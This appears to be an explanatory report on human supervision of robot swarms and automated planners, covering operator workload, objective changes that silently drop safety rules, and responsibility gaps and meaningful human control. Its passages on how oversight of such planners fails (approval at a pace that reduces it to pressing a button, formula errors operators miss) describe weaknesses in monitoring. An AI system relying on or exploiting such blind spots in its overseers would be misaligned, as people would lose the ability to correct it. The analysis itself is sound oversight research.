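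In the main simulation, 80 robots completed 32 tasks with 482 subtasks in about 180 seconds. At one point the operator raised the priority of one task and assigned ten robots to another. There weren't enough robots of the required type for both requests, so the interface displayed the conflict, and the operator chose the first request. Displaying the conflict is useful because an operator in a hurry could easily overlook it.

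The planner detects requests that are impossible to satisfy together, but not requests that defeat the operator's purpose. Suppose one mission's formula contains both the search of room 12 and the rule about checking for gas first. The officer cancels that mission to free some robots, which removes the whole formula, including the gas rule. When the officer later asks for a quick search of room 12, no warning appears because the new request is feasible.

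A change of objective may also take effect late, because the planner does not interrupt tasks already under way. Stopping them halfway could be unsafe or wasteful. When the operator made a surveillance task more urgent, a team busy with another task finished it first. In Chen and colleagues' chemical plant example, a rescue likewise had to wait while robots dealt with a fire. An officer who orders robots out of a building needs a separate command that overrides this policy.

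The benefit of human supervision is clearest when the operator has information that the planner lacks. In a second simulation, with 12 drones on a disaster-relief mission, the planner treated a routine delivery and an urgent rescue as two valid missions. The operator noticed that the delivery was getting in the way of the rescue and cancelled the delivery.

An operator probably could not follow the larger simulation closely enough to notice such things reliably. Spending one second on each of the 482 subtasks would take eight minutes, but the whole mission lasted three. The planner also produced a new plan about every 15 seconds. Wang and colleagues say the operator can approve the teams and their tasks, but at this pace approval would mean little more than pressing a button. They did not measure workload or test how many problems operators miss. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, the operator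 acted about once every five seconds, which leaves even less time for reading.

An apparent discrepancy in Wang and colleagues' simulation illustrates the difficulty. The formula they print as the template for every mission forbids any capture task until a surveillance task has been done. In their account of the first mission, however, robots began with a capture task, and the surveillance task had to wait for it. The printed formula may simply contain a mistake. The interface displays such formulas to the operator, but the reported success rate is 100% whether or not the formula is wrong, and an operator could easily miss such a mistake, as with Chen and colleagues' rule about gas fires.

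Operators therefore need different checks for different parts of the objective. Approval before the start suits conditions that rarely change, such as the gas rule, because the officer can examine them without time pressure. Supervision by exception suits events that nobody can foresee, but it works only if the system shows the operator the right exceptions. The system might do this with a short list of changes, such as "room 12 no longer has a gas check", but not with a list of 482 subtasks.

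### Who decides and who answers for the result

All these systems have a human in charge, but they leave different decisions to the machines.

| Decision | OFFSET exercise | Ji and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to achieve | Team's prepared plan and the commander | Operator | Operator |
| When to begin | Commander, phase by phase | Operator, by approving the plan | Planner |
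| Which robots take part | Dispatcher, unless the commander names them | LLM, with the operator's approval | Planner, unless the operator reassigns them |
| Which routes they take | Each vehicle | LLM, with the operator's approval | Each team |

People can also make important decisions long before a mission. In the OFFSET exercise, a lookup table determined which tags counted as enemies, and a match triggered the vehicle's response. The commander received notices about new sightings but did not classify them. In a building search, an engineer might decide months in advance how warm and how still a shape must be to count as a casualty, and the officer in charge of the search would not have defined its target.

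Longo's report examines who should answer for the results of a swarm's actions. We usually hold a person responsible by tracing a harm back through an action to that person's decision and intention. Suppose robots block the exit during a search, and an injured person dies because rescuers can't get through. The swarm's designers, managers, commanders and operators each contributed something, and each can point to the others. Following earlier philosophers, Longo calls this a responsibility gap and adopts a distinction between four kinds.

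| Gap | What it would mean in this case |
|---|---|
| Culpability | Nobody can fairly be blamed for the death |
| Moral accountability | Nobody involved can explain why the robots gathered there |
| Public accountability | The fire service can't give the public an explanation |
| Active responsibility | Nobody beforehand had the awareness, ability and motivation to prevent it |

Putting an operator nominally in charge doesn't close these gaps. According to Longo, effective oversight requires the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions. An operator who lacks them may become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, the person closest to the machine who is blamed for a failure of the whole system. This is a realistic worry because Wang and colleagues' operator can't always stop a task under way, and the OFFSET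 commander was most overloaded when trying to find out what the vehicles were doing.

Longo therefore wants organisations to assign responsibilities before a deployment, in proportion to each person's real ability and authority. Interface engineers would answer for displays that hide uncertainty, and operators for how they monitor the robots and when they intervene. Mission commanders would answer for the objective and the acceptable risks, and the organisation for training and procedures. An operator who ignored the crowd at the exit when it was visible on the map would be at fault, but if the map merged ten robots into one small icon, the fault would lie mainly with its designers. Logs should record what people knew at the time, so that reviewers can later distinguish an overloaded operator from a careless one.

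The opposing view holds that a person is responsible only if they can intervene knowingly and deliberately. Longo rejects this as unrealistic about how people act in complex systems. A defender could reply that if nobody can exercise such control over 80 robots, the fire service should use fewer or slower robots instead of accepting a weaker standard. Dividing responsibility among four roles might also give everybody another excuse. Srinivasan and colleagues' AI agents did better with one safety lead than when all of them were responsible, and people in organisations are also tempted to leave a shared problem to somebody else.

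The two views overlap, because Longo also asks for "meaningful human control" and gives two conditions for it. The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant facts and to people's reasons. A robot that searches room 7 after everybody has left fails this condition. The second, tracing, requires at least one person to understand what the system can do and its possible effects, and to accept responsibility for it. The OFFSET commanders met much of this second condition because they had helped build the system. If another team took it over, most of that understanding would stay with the engineers.

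The disagreement is about whether the person who understands the system must also be the person who can intervene. Longo allows these to be different people who act at different times, and for some harms that is enough. If a search repeatedly neglects one part of a city, an engineer can find the cause in the logs and correct it before the next mission. If robots block a fire exit, there is no time for this, so somebody at the scene has to recognise the problem and have the power to move them. The fire service should name that person before the search begins.
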